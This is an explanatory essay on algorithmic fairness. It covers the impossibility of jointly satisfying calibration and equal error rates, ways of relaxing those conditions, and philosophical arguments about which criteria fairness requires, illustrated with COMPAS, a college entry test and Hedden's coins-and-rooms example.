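The entry test shows how far apart the average scores can be. To calibrate it within groups, the college would have to score a pass as 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and a fail as 0.2 in group A and about 0.06 in group B. People who complete the course would then have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B, and people who do not complete it would average 0.32 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

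When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, but it does not tell people apart. Equal base rates do not guarantee that a more informative score satisfying the conditions exists. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that such a score exists exactly when some informative calibrated score is already balanced, or when one informative calibrated score gives a higher average to the first group's positive class and another gives a higher average to the second group's. In the second case, a designer can balance the averages by mixing the two scores at random. If people with identical records must get identical scores, deciding whether any informative solution exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

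The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. They may be based partly on group membership or chance, or assigned by a person. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem therefore applies to human decision-makers as much as to software. A judge who sorts defendants into likely and unlikely reoffenders by intuition also has error rates and a positive predictive value in each group, and the same equations constrain them. Going back to unaided judges would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, though it might have hidden it, since judges seldom write down their estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates the chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, give different average estimates to healthy men and healthy women, or give different average estimates to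 male and female carriers.

### How much the conflict allows

Nobody needs these conditions to hold exactly, so a practical question is how nearly they can hold together. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if all three hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with a positive label have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

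f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

f(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does, but slowly. With a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105. The base rates in ProPublica's data differ by more than that, 0.12, so a score within that tolerance would have to average almost 0.9 among people who were arrested again. With a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out in the COMPAS case.

That might suggest that a little flexibility solves the problem, but the bound is looser than it needs to be. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derived an exact equation instead. For a score calibrated within groups, it reads

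(p_A − p_B) × (1 − (y_A − x_A)) = p_B × (y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B) × (x_A − x_B)

The term y_A − x_A is how much higher the average score is for people in group A with a positive label than for those with a negative one. For a poor predictor this term is small, so the left-hand side nearly equals the difference in base rates. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two failures of balance, so at least one of them must be about as large as that difference.

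COMPAS is in this position. Suppose each defendant's score is the observed rearrest frequency for defendants of the same race in the same category, low or higher. In ProPublica's counts, the average score is then only 8 percentage points higher for black defendants with a new arrest than for black defendants without one, and the difference for white defendants is 9 points. The equation therefore requires large differences in average score between the races. These are 10 points among people with a new arrest and 12 among people without one, compared with a base-rate difference of 12 points. A calibrated score could reduce both racial differences to 5 points only if it separated the people who are arrested again from the others by at least 58 points on average.

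### Demographic parity against the other two

When base rates differ between two groups, demographic parity conflicts with calibration and, separately, with equalized odds. A score calibrated within each group has an average equal to that group's base rate, so its distribution must differ between the groups, although their selection rates may still match at a particular threshold. Under equalized odds, the share of each group that a decision selects is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The selection rates therefore differ unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the decision is unrelated to the label.

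The formula explains why the entry test selected 50% of group A but only 32% of group B. The gap between the selection rates grows as the test gets better at distinguishing completers from non-completers.

Matsui Smola and Smola turned this into a limit on approximate solutions. For a yes-or-no decision, TPR − FPR in either group is at most the difference in selection rates plus the larger of the differences in the two error rates, all divided by the difference in base rates. If the college tolerated differences of 5 percentage points in both selection rates and error rates, and base rates were 30 points apart, TPR − FPR could be at most 10/30, or about 0.33, compared with 0.6 for the entry test.

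The same argument limits fair representation learning, a popular technique in which designers replace people's records with new features that hide group membership, hoping that any model built on them will be fair. When base rates differ, features that have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same label, contain no information about the label.

Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends that organisations compare base rates before enforcing or relying on demographic parity. This is sensible if they can trust the labels.

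### An accounting identity

The theorems so far show that a score must generally fall short on calibration within groups, equal error rates, or both. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculated by how much, for scores that are globally calibrated. Global calibration is weaker than calibration within groups because it requires only that a fraction z of the people with score z, in both groups combined, have a positive label.

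Write Z for the score, and let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. At each score, miscalibration is the frequency of positive labels in group A minus that in group B. Elzayn and Goldin give it the weight q(1 − q) times the share of the population with that score, where q is the proportion of those people who belong to group A. The weight is small where few people have the score or where nearly all of them come from one group. The weighted sum is δ_C. Imbalance is the corresponding difference in average scores among people with the same label, weighted in the same way, and its sum is δ_B. The identity is

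δ_B + δ_C = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Z)². The bracketed term is group A's share of people with a positive label minus its share of people with a negative label, and it is zero exactly when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

To derive the identity, one uses covariance, a measure of how far two variables rise and fall together. Because G is either 0 or 1, a difference between the groups' averages multiplied by q(1 − q) is a covariance with G. So δ_C is the average covariance of Y and G among people with the same score, and δ_B is the average covariance of Z and G among people with the same label. Any covariance is the sum of the average covariance within categories and the covariance between the categories' averages. Sorting people by score gives

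Cov(Y, G) = δ_C + Cov(Z, G)

because global calibration makes the average label at each score equal to the score. Sorting them by label gives

Cov(Z, G) = δ_B + (m₁ − m₀) × Cov(Y, G)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of people with positive and negative labels, over both groups. Substituting the second equation into the first,

δ_B + δ_C = (1 − (m₁ − m₀)) × Cov(Y, G)

Finally, Cov(Y, G) is the variance of Y times the bracket in the identity. For a globally calibrated score of a yes-or-no label, the variance of Y times 1 − (m₁ − m₀) is the mean squared error. This last step fails for labels with more than two values. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If every form of unfairness is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

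A classifier always meets the assumption, because one can score each person by the frequency of positive labels in their category. The left-hand side then has four parts, which come from the differences between the groups in PPV, the share of rejected people whose label is positive, the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

The entry test has two groups of 1,000 people. Of the 820 who passed, 560 complete the course, and of the 1,180 who failed, 140 do. The two scores are 0.683 and 0.119, and the mean squared error is 0.150. Group A accounts for 500 of the 700 completers and 500 of the 1,300 non-completers, a difference in shares of 0.330. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error gives 0.0496, using unrounded figures. On the other side of the equation, the 30-point difference in PPV has a weight of 0.098 and contributes 0.0293. The difference in completion rates among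 people who failed, 20% against 6%, has a weight of 0.144 and contributes 0.0203. The error rates are equal, so they contribute nothing. The second column below repeats the calculation for the redesigned test, in which 80% of those who pass in each group complete the course.

| | Original test | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| Total budget | 0.0496 | 0.0391 |
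| From the difference in PPV | 0.0293 | 0 |
| From the difference among people who failed | 0.0203 | 0.0231 |
| From the difference in true positive rates | 0 | 0 |
| From the difference in false positive rates | 0 | 0.0160 |

The redesign removes one form of unfairness and introduces another. The total also falls, because the new test is more accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in this setting. A change that doesn't affect the score's accuracy can only shift unfairness from one form to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness.

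They tested this on ProPublica's data and three other standard datasets, training their own models to predict the label without using group membership. In one experiment, they gave four kinds of model more and more features and recalibrated each model globally. As the error fell, δ_B + δ_C also fell, close to the line given by the identity. Because the identity holds algebraically, this mainly confirms that the quantities can be estimated well from samples of ordinary size.

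In the other, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied fairness methods from two widely used software packages, along with a regression that penalises imbalance directly. On the COMPAS data, methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. They also tended to increase the total of the two, because they made the predictions worse. Increasing the penalty on imbalance reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration. When they penalised imbalance only among people with a new arrest, imbalance among people without one reversed direction.

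The word "budget" can mislead because the terms have signs. A difference that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B, and the identity fixes only the net amount, so the total can be zero even when the test is worthless for one group. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a base rate of 50%. In group A the test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, while in group B it is no better than a coin toss, so both rates are 50%. Completers are 30 points more likely to pass in group A, and non-completers are 30 points more likely to pass in group B, so these differences cancel. The differences in completion rates among those who pass and those who fail also cancel.

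Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that such offsets may not be ethically acceptable. They suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest violation, or about the sum of the violations' absolute sizes, should minimise that quantity instead. Their claim that accuracy and fairness go together holds for the net total, but a more accurate score could still have larger violations in opposite directions.

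### Finite lists of criteria

If three criteria conflict, an auditor might drop some of them and use a longer list of weaker criteria that can all be met at once. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of such criteria can guarantee that the groups do not differ in some other way.

In their framework, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features in the two groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 for anyone the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. Two groups can have the same average debt of 5,000 dollars even if everyone in one group owes exactly that amount, while half of the other group owes nothing and half owes 10,000. Comparing the share of people who owe more than 8,000 would reveal this difference, but two other groups could match on both measures and still differ on a third.

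The general proof represents the difference between the groups' distributions as a vector, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the groups satisfy it when δ is perpendicular to that direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many dimensions, so δ can be perpendicular to every criterion on the list. The direction of δ is then a new criterion that the groups violate.

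The theorem assumes that the groups' feature distributions differ, that the list of criteria is finite, and that the space comes from a characteristic kernel, a measure of similarity between people that represents any two different distributions by different points. To show that every list can be satisfied by groups that still differ, Matsui Smola and Smola also assume that the features can take infinitely many values. If the features can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to establish that the distributions are the same. An auditor who cares only about the averages of d features, and weighted sums of those averages, needs only d comparisons.

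Unlike the earlier results, the theorem holds even when base rates are equal. It concerns what satisfying the criteria can prove, so it does not depend on a conflict between them.

It also sets a very high standard, because two groups would pass every possible test only if they had the same distribution of all their features. Few people think fairness requires this. Men and women could differ in shoe size without any lender treating either group unfairly. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

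Their measurements suggest that a few well-chosen criteria can remove most of the difference between groups in real data. They based the criteria on the directions in which people's features vary most, then measured how much of the squared difference between the groups remained after satisfying the first few. On the COMPAS data, two criteria left about 10%, and anything beyond that was too small to distinguish from noise. A dataset on American incomes needed 12 criteria to reach the same level, and Californian census data needed 30. But these criteria are mathematical constructions, and an auditor who compared ordinary features one at a time could need more. On the American income data, getting down to 10% took 34 comparisons when the features were taken in column order, but only 4 when the features that differed most came first.

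## What becomes possible when the conditions are relaxed

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates rests on several assumptions. The rates of both kinds of error must match exactly across groups, and the same score or decision must meet every criterion. The outcome is yes or no, and base rates don't change with the rule an institution adopts. Researchers have tried dropping each assumption, and each change has a different drawback.

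### Matching only one kind of error

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) kept calibration within groups but required only one kind of error to match across groups. For example, people with a positive label might have to receive the same average score in both groups, while the averages for people with a negative label could differ. A designer could instead equalise a weighted sum of the two kinds of error.

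The procedure starts from the most accurate calibrated score available for each group. One group usually does better on the chosen measure, and by assumption nobody knows how to improve the other group's scores. The designer therefore worsens the better-served group's scores by replacing those of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the chosen members are a random sample of the group, so the share of them with a positive label equals the base rate.

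Suppose the college from the earlier examples has a much better entry test, which 95% of completers and 5% of non-completers pass in both groups. As before, half of group A and a fifth of group B complete the course. Calibrated scores then average 0.905 among group A's completers and 0.785 among group B's. To equalize these averages, the college must ignore the test results of a random 30% or so of group A and give those people the group's base rate, 0.5, as their score. This share is the gap between the two averages, 0.12, divided by the difference between group A's average and its base rate, 0.905 − 0.5. Completers then average 0.785 in both groups. But the average for group A's non-completers rises from 0.095 to 0.215 while group B's stays at 0.054, so the gap among non-completers widens from 0.04 to 0.16.

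Pleiss and colleagues called their own method "fundamentally unsatisfactory". It achieves equality entirely by making predictions worse for group A, without improving them for anyone in group B. The institution also ignores information about people chosen at random, which would be hard to defend to a patient or a defendant. Another method might spread the burden more evenly, but it could not reduce the number of errors. Once the worse-served group's scores are as good as they can be, calibration and the single constraint determine how inaccurate the other group's scores must be. A second constraint of the same kind would again require perfect prediction.

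Sometimes calibrated scores cannot satisfy even one additional constraint. The designer can make scores less informative for the better-served group, but even giving everyone in that group its base rate may not be enough to match the other group. With the college's original test, calibrated scores averaged 0.41 among group B's completers, but no calibrated score for group A can average less than 0.5 among its completers. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to equalise the average COMPAS score of black and white defendants with no new arrest. In the calibrated two-category version of COMPAS used earlier, black defendants with no new arrest average 0.48. The base rate for white defendants is 0.39, so those with no new arrest would average only 0.39 even if the score contained no information about individuals. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most useful change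 would be to predict black defendants' outcomes better, with more data or more informative features.

The procedure did work on two other datasets. When the task was to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, it equalised the average scores of high-earning men and women but widened the gap among lower earners. Its drawbacks were small only in a dataset on heart disease, where the weighted errors for middle-aged and older adults were already almost equal.

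### Allowing small differences

Few practitioners need error rates to match exactly. Suppose that 40% of group B complete the course instead of 20%, and that the original test has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. If 20% of non-completers pass the test in group A and 15% in group B, the positive predictive values are 80% and 78%. Each of the three rates then differs between the groups by at most five percentage points. If only 20% of group B complete the course, a five-point tolerance is too small to accommodate all three rates. Even if group B's true positive rate rose to 85% and its false positive rate stayed at 15%, its positive predictive value would be 59%.

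In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how many more combinations of error rates such tolerances allow. They restricted every rate to whole percentages and used a solver to count the combinations in which the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value all matched between groups within a given tolerance. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many combinations even when base rates differed by almost 20 points, especially if both were near 50%. The totals depend on the restriction to whole percentages, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

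They then used five real datasets, on Ukrainian exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh, and American incomes, jobs and travel. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they tested whether they could select a given share of the people and keep each group's three rates between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Up to 70% of the people selected could have a positive label, and the fairness conditions were not allowed to lower that figure. In 15 combinations this was possible whatever share they selected, and in 14 of those 15 the groups' base rates differed by less than ten points. In another 14 it was possible only for some shares, and in three it was never possible. One of those three also had base rates less than ten points apart, but they were 4% and 11%, so one was more than twice the other.

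These results are less encouraging than they look because the program chose people using their true labels, which a real predictor does not have. The results show only that acceptable selections exist, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes them.

The test can also be very weak when the selection is small. In the diabetes data, about 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive label, yet the program found acceptable selections containing 5 to 10% of the people. With these base rates, a tool could select 20 of 1,000 women and 110 of 1,000 men, of whom 14 and 77 have diabetes. The positive predictive value would be 70% and the false positive rate 6% for both sexes. The false negative rates would be 98% for women and 83% for men, which is within the permitted ratio. But the tool would find less than 2% of the women with diabetes and 17% of the men. Bell and colleagues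 used ratios because a limit on differences would let very unequal small rates pass, such as 0.2% and 4%. A limit on ratios similarly lets very unequal detection rates pass when both false negative rates are close to 100%.

These results are consistent with the approximate impossibility theorem. With a tolerance of 5%, the bound that Kleinberg and colleagues proved rules something out only when base rates differ by more than 32 percentage points, and every dataset except diabetes had a smaller gap. The theorem also requires approximate calibration at every score, whereas Bell and colleagues compare only the people selected. In the example with base rates of 50% and 40%, the share of applicants who failed the test but would complete the course is 20% of those who failed in group A and 14% in group B, and none of Bell and colleagues' conditions limits that difference.

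Much less is possible if a score must be exactly calibrated within groups. When base rates are ten points apart, keeping differences in average score to five points requires a score that separates people with positive and negative labels by at least 50 points on average, according to the equation Matsui Smola and Smola derived. The required separation rises to 75 points when base rates are 20 points apart.

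Allowing a tolerance also weakens what an audit can establish. Matsui Smola and Smola show that even when m independent criteria each hold to within ε, some other criterion must fail if the overall distance between the groups' feature distributions is greater than √m × ε.

### Different criteria for the score and the decision

The impossibility theorems apply calibration and equal error rates to the same thing, either a score or a decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead requires the score to be calibrated within groups and the decision based on it to have equal error rates. Whoever uses the score applies the same threshold to everyone.

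The original entry test can meet both requirements. A pass gave a calibrated score of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and a fail gave 0.2 in group A and 0.06 in group B. If the college admits everyone who scores above 0.4, it admits exactly those who passed, so its decisions have the same error rates in both groups even though the base rates differ.

With a threshold of 0.6, the college would admit nobody from group B. Reich and Vijaykumar proved that a decision can come from a calibrated score with threshold c exactly when, in each group, the positive predictive value is at least c and the share of rejected people with a positive label is below c. If both conditions hold, a designer can give everyone selected in a group a score equal to the share of them with a positive label, and do the same for everyone rejected. The threshold then falls between the two scores.

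Equal error rates can therefore be combined with calibration if some pair of rates is achievable in both groups and satisfies

TPR/FPR ≥ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p_L)/p_L

(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) > (1 − c)/c × p_H/(1 − p_H)

where p_L and p_H are the lower and higher base rates. For the college, a threshold of 0.4 requires a true positive rate at least 2.7 times the false positive rate, and the test's rates of 80% and 20% give a ratio of 4. A threshold of 0.6 requires a ratio of 6, which this test can satisfy only if the college admits nobody. Better data would help, because more accurate predictions make more pairs of error rates achievable.

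Reich and Vijaykumar used the method to adjust COMPAS scores and eliminated the difference in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on the same tool because they constrained average scores, which depend on everyone's score, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar constrained only which side of the threshold people fall on.

Their second application was to lending. They used an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. A hypothetical lender approved only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying. Here they equalised only the true positive rates of people with and without education beyond secondary school.

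| | Payers approved, more educated | Payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no fairness constraint | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All data, equal true positive rates and calibration | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data left out, no fairness constraint | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalising the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration added nothing to that. The common practice of leaving out sensitive data was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups. But equalising the rates did lead the lender to turn down more of the better-educated people who would have paid.

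This approach gives up predictive parity, so a student admitted from group A is still more likely to complete the course than one admitted from group B. It also usually has to randomise some scores. The designer needs to know the threshold, or a narrow range for it, in advance. That is a serious limitation for a tool like COMPAS, whose users can set their own cut-offs.

### Outcomes with more than two values

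Many systems predict a quantity, such as a patient's medical costs. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example in which calibration and balance both hold for such a quantity, even though the groups have different averages and the predictions are imperfect.

In the example, Y is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It could be the share of a debt that someone repays. The only available feature, X, records whether Y is greater than 1/2. The best prediction from X is the middle of the relevant half, so the score is 0.25 when X = 0 and 0.75 when X = 1. Group 1 makes up 10% of the people in the lower half and 90% of those in the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to Y. The average outcome is therefore 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in the other group.

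The score is calibrated within groups because everybody with a score of 0.25 comes from the lower half, where both groups average 0.25. The same reasoning applies to 0.75. Balance now requires people with the same Y to have the same average score in each group, and they do because Y determines X, which determines the score. Individual predictions can still be wrong by as much as 0.25.

The accounting identity for outcomes of any kind explains why this works:

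δ_B + δ_C = Cov(E[G | Y], Y − E[Z | Y])

The covariance on the right-hand side measures whether prediction errors rise or fall together with group 1's share of the people at each outcome. Within each half of the example, the errors run from −0.25 to 0.25 and average zero while group 1's share stays constant, so the covariance is zero. With a yes-or-no outcome, an imperfect calibrated score is always too low on average for people with Y = 1 and too high for those with Y = 0, so the errors cannot cancel in this way if base rates differ.

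Elzayn and Goldin also gave two conditions that together bring back the impossibility for globally calibrated scores. Group 1's share must only rise, or only fall, as Y increases, and the average score of people with outcome y must change no faster than y itself. Under the second condition, the average error (outcome minus score) never falls as y rises. Two quantities that each move in only one direction have zero covariance only if one of them is constant, so either the groups have the same distribution of outcomes or prediction is perfect. The example satisfies the first condition but violates the second, since the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at Y = 1/2. Ordinary regression models tend to pull predictions towards the average, which makes the second condition plausible in many applications.

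The example is also close to an exception that the original theorem allows. Its score predicts perfectly which half a person is in, and its remaining errors are unrelated to group. If group 1's share rose gradually within each half, its members would have higher outcomes than other people with the same score, and calibration would fail. The example also does not help when the outcome of interest is a yes-or-no event such as rearrest. Using a richer outcome weakens the link between accuracy and fairness, because a more accurate score can have a larger total of miscalibration and imbalance.

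### When people respond to the rule

All of these approaches treat base rates as fixed. But how a tax agency chooses whom to audit may affect how many people file honestly. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) used this kind of response to equalize two groups' base rates, which makes equal error rates and predictive parity compatible.

In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement. Compliance has a private cost, which may be negative for people who would comply anyway. The institution sees a noisy signal of what the person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. A favourable decision is worth r to the person, an amount that Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so people comply if their cost is at most

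r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this level. An institution can therefore first equalise the error rates by randomising some decisions, then set the stakes separately for each group so that equal shares comply. The two groups then have identical confusion matrices, in proportion to their size, and so the same positive predictive value. Penn and Patty proved that this is always possible in their model without discouraging compliance in either group.

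Suppose compliance costs are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Without incentives, 50% of group A and 16% of group B comply. If the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%, the institution can raise group B's compliance to 50% by setting the stakes at 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for group B and at zero for group A. It could raise the stakes for both groups, but they would have to stay about 1.67 higher for group B to keep compliance equal, so a favourable decision would always be worth more to members of group B.

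Unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group has higher costs throughout, meaning that a smaller share of its members fall below any given cost level. If neither group has higher costs throughout, some common level of stakes produces equal compliance. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, this raises compliance to 84% in each group. In another, equal stakes equalize compliance only if they are negative, so that the institution in effect punishes compliance. Compliance then falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

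In cases where stakes must differ, the institution gives up the principle that the same decision should have the same consequences for everyone. Penn and Patty point out that income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits already depart from this principle. But those depend on income, and a fine that depended on race would be much harder to justify. The institution would also need to know how strongly each group responds to incentives, which is difficult when compliance costs are private.

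The model suits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate the rule and change what they do. It does not apply to a medical diagnosis or anything that has already happened. Penn and Patty also hold each group's costs and the quality of its signals constant. They contrast this with Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in which a policy changes the population over time until the differences between the groups disappear.

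## Whether the incompatibility is a moral conflict

The impossibility theorems are results in arithmetic, and arithmetic alone cannot show that anybody acts unfairly. The argument that unfairness is unavoidable also needs a moral premise. In steps, it runs:

1. A predictor is fair only if it is calibrated within groups, and only if its error rates are the same in each group.
2. When base rates differ, no imperfect predictor meets both conditions.
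3. Real predictors are imperfect, and the groups people worry about usually have different base rates.
4. So almost every real predictor is unfair.

The second step is the theorem, and few people would dispute the third, so the step most open to challenge is the first, which makes each criterion necessary for fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes several scholars who accepted the pessimistic conclusion, including the legal scholar Sandra Mayson ("Race neutrality is not attainable"), and replies that the first step is false. One fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to refute that step.

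### People, coins and rooms

In Hedden's deliberately artificial example, an organiser hands out biased coins at random, one to each person, and then sends each person at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, which counts as the positive outcome. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use room assignments, the labels are not a proxy for rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do better.

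Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 people with 0.75 coins and 1 of the 8 with 0.125 coins get heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 people with 0.6 coins and 4 of the 10 with 0.4 coins get heads.

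| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of predicted tails that land tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
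| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

This predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature and satisfies only calibration within groups. The base rates are equal, so the violations do not come from the conflict that the theorems describe. The violated criteria include both Northpointe's predictive parity and ProPublica's equal error rates.

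If the predictor is perfectly fair, as Hedden thinks, then violating the ten criteria is not unfair at all, even in a way that other considerations could outweigh. The violations could still be evidence of another problem, such as a predictor relying on a proxy for race. But if calibration is the only criterion that fairness might require, the first step of the argument fails and there is no dilemma.

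Hedden argues briefly for calibration. Without it, a user would have to read the same score differently for different groups, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is sufficient, since fairness might also require a predictor to ignore group membership. That requirement could conflict with calibration, which would bring back a smaller dilemma. If the coins had no labels, and people knew only that every coin in room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance, a calibrated score would have to use the room. Hedden would then give up the requirement to ignore the group.

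### Replies to the example

Hedden argues that the organiser could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions about coins without making them unfair. This is his reply to the objection that such predictions cannot be unfair because nothing depends on them. He also thinks that if only decisions can be unfair, the criteria should apply to decisions rather than scores.

A more serious complaint is that rooms have no social meaning. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands, whereas race has shaped where people live, which schools they attend and how the police treat them. Hedden accepts this but says that a counterexample need not be realistic. He also offers a less idealized version, which uses any algorithm that predicts loan default or reoffending, provided that each score equals the person's real probability. Past injustice affects the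 features the algorithm uses, and the people it scores are sent to two rooms at random. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm has not treated anyone unfairly because of their room.

The rooms example refutes the claim that error rates must match between any two groups. It does not refute the narrower claim that they must match between groups with a history of subordination, because people sorted into rooms have no such history as a group. Because people are assigned at random, a gap in error rates could easily arise by chance with 20 people in each room, but would almost certainly be tiny with 20,000. A large gap between two races has causes other than chance, and the example doesn't show whether those causes make it unfair.

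Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to the example on different grounds. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, so the number on the label is a fact about that coin alone. A tool like COMPAS has to estimate a defendant's probability of arrest from what similar people did, because nobody can release the same defendant many times and count the arrests. The paper compares two car insurers, one that bases a driver's premium on that driver's own record and one that bases it on the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Many people feel that the second insurer's practice needs justifying, because it makes the driver pay for what others have done.

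Viganò and colleagues connect this feeling to a principle that several philosophers defend, that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this claim, for example when a doctor needs statistics to save a patient. But if predictions from other people's data always need a justification, the justification might require that the harm of mistakes fall proportionately on different groups. Equalized odds might then be the right way to measure this.

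The principle is controversial. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that judging people by their own past also relies on generalisations. The conclusion is also modest. Viganò and colleagues have shown that Hedden's labelled coins differ from COMPAS scores in a way that might matter, but they do not claim to know which criterion, if any, makes group-based prediction acceptable. Hedden's second version, in which the scores could come from other people's data, is harder for them to answer. They might call its predictions unfair for ignoring individuality, but it would be odd to say the predictions are unfair because of the rooms people are in.

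### One threshold, unequal error rates

Hedden's rooms have different error rates because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly borderline ones. The same happens with defendants. Suppose a court knows everyone's true risk of rearrest and detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants. In group A, 50 people have a 10% risk and 50 have a 50% risk. In group B, 80 have a 10% risk and 20 have a 50% risk.

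| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, would not be rearrested | 25 | 10 |
| Released | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, rearrested | 5 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 25 of 70 (36%) | 10 of 82 (12%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The court applies the same standard to everyone, and its estimates could not be better, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B. To raise group B's rate to 36%, the court would have to detain about 21 more of its members, each with only a 10% risk. To lower group A's rate to 12%, it would have to release about 33 people with a 50% risk, of whom about 16 would be rearrested.

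Economists who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal defendants, those just above or below the threshold, reveal the standard the court applies. Error rates also count everyone further from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, found a similar pattern in Broward County. They fitted their own model of violent rearrest to 3,377 of ProPublica's defendants, without using race, and chose the single threshold that would detain 30% of them. That threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent rearrest, it would detain 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white.

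Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that designers should usually estimate risk as accurately as they can, using group membership if it improves the estimates, and then treat similarly risky people similarly. For example, women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime later, so a score that ignores sex can exaggerate women's risk, and Wisconsin has turned to separate tools for women and men.

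This is a strong defence of unequal error rates when the risk estimates are good. But "true risk" always depends on what the court knows. People rated at 50% risk might include some who would be rated at 20% and others at 80% if the court had a better record. If the record is poorer for group A than for group B, the court will detain more of group A's harmless defendants, and the reason will be hard to see because both groups face the same threshold.

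### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Checking calibration does not reveal this problem, and a dishonest designer can exploit it. Corbett-Davies and Pierson describe a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant while appearing to detain anyone with a risk above 30%. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to sort black defendants into three categories with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated because defendants of both races reoffend at the rates their scores indicate. Under the 30% threshold, black defendants in the highest category are detained and all white defendants are released.

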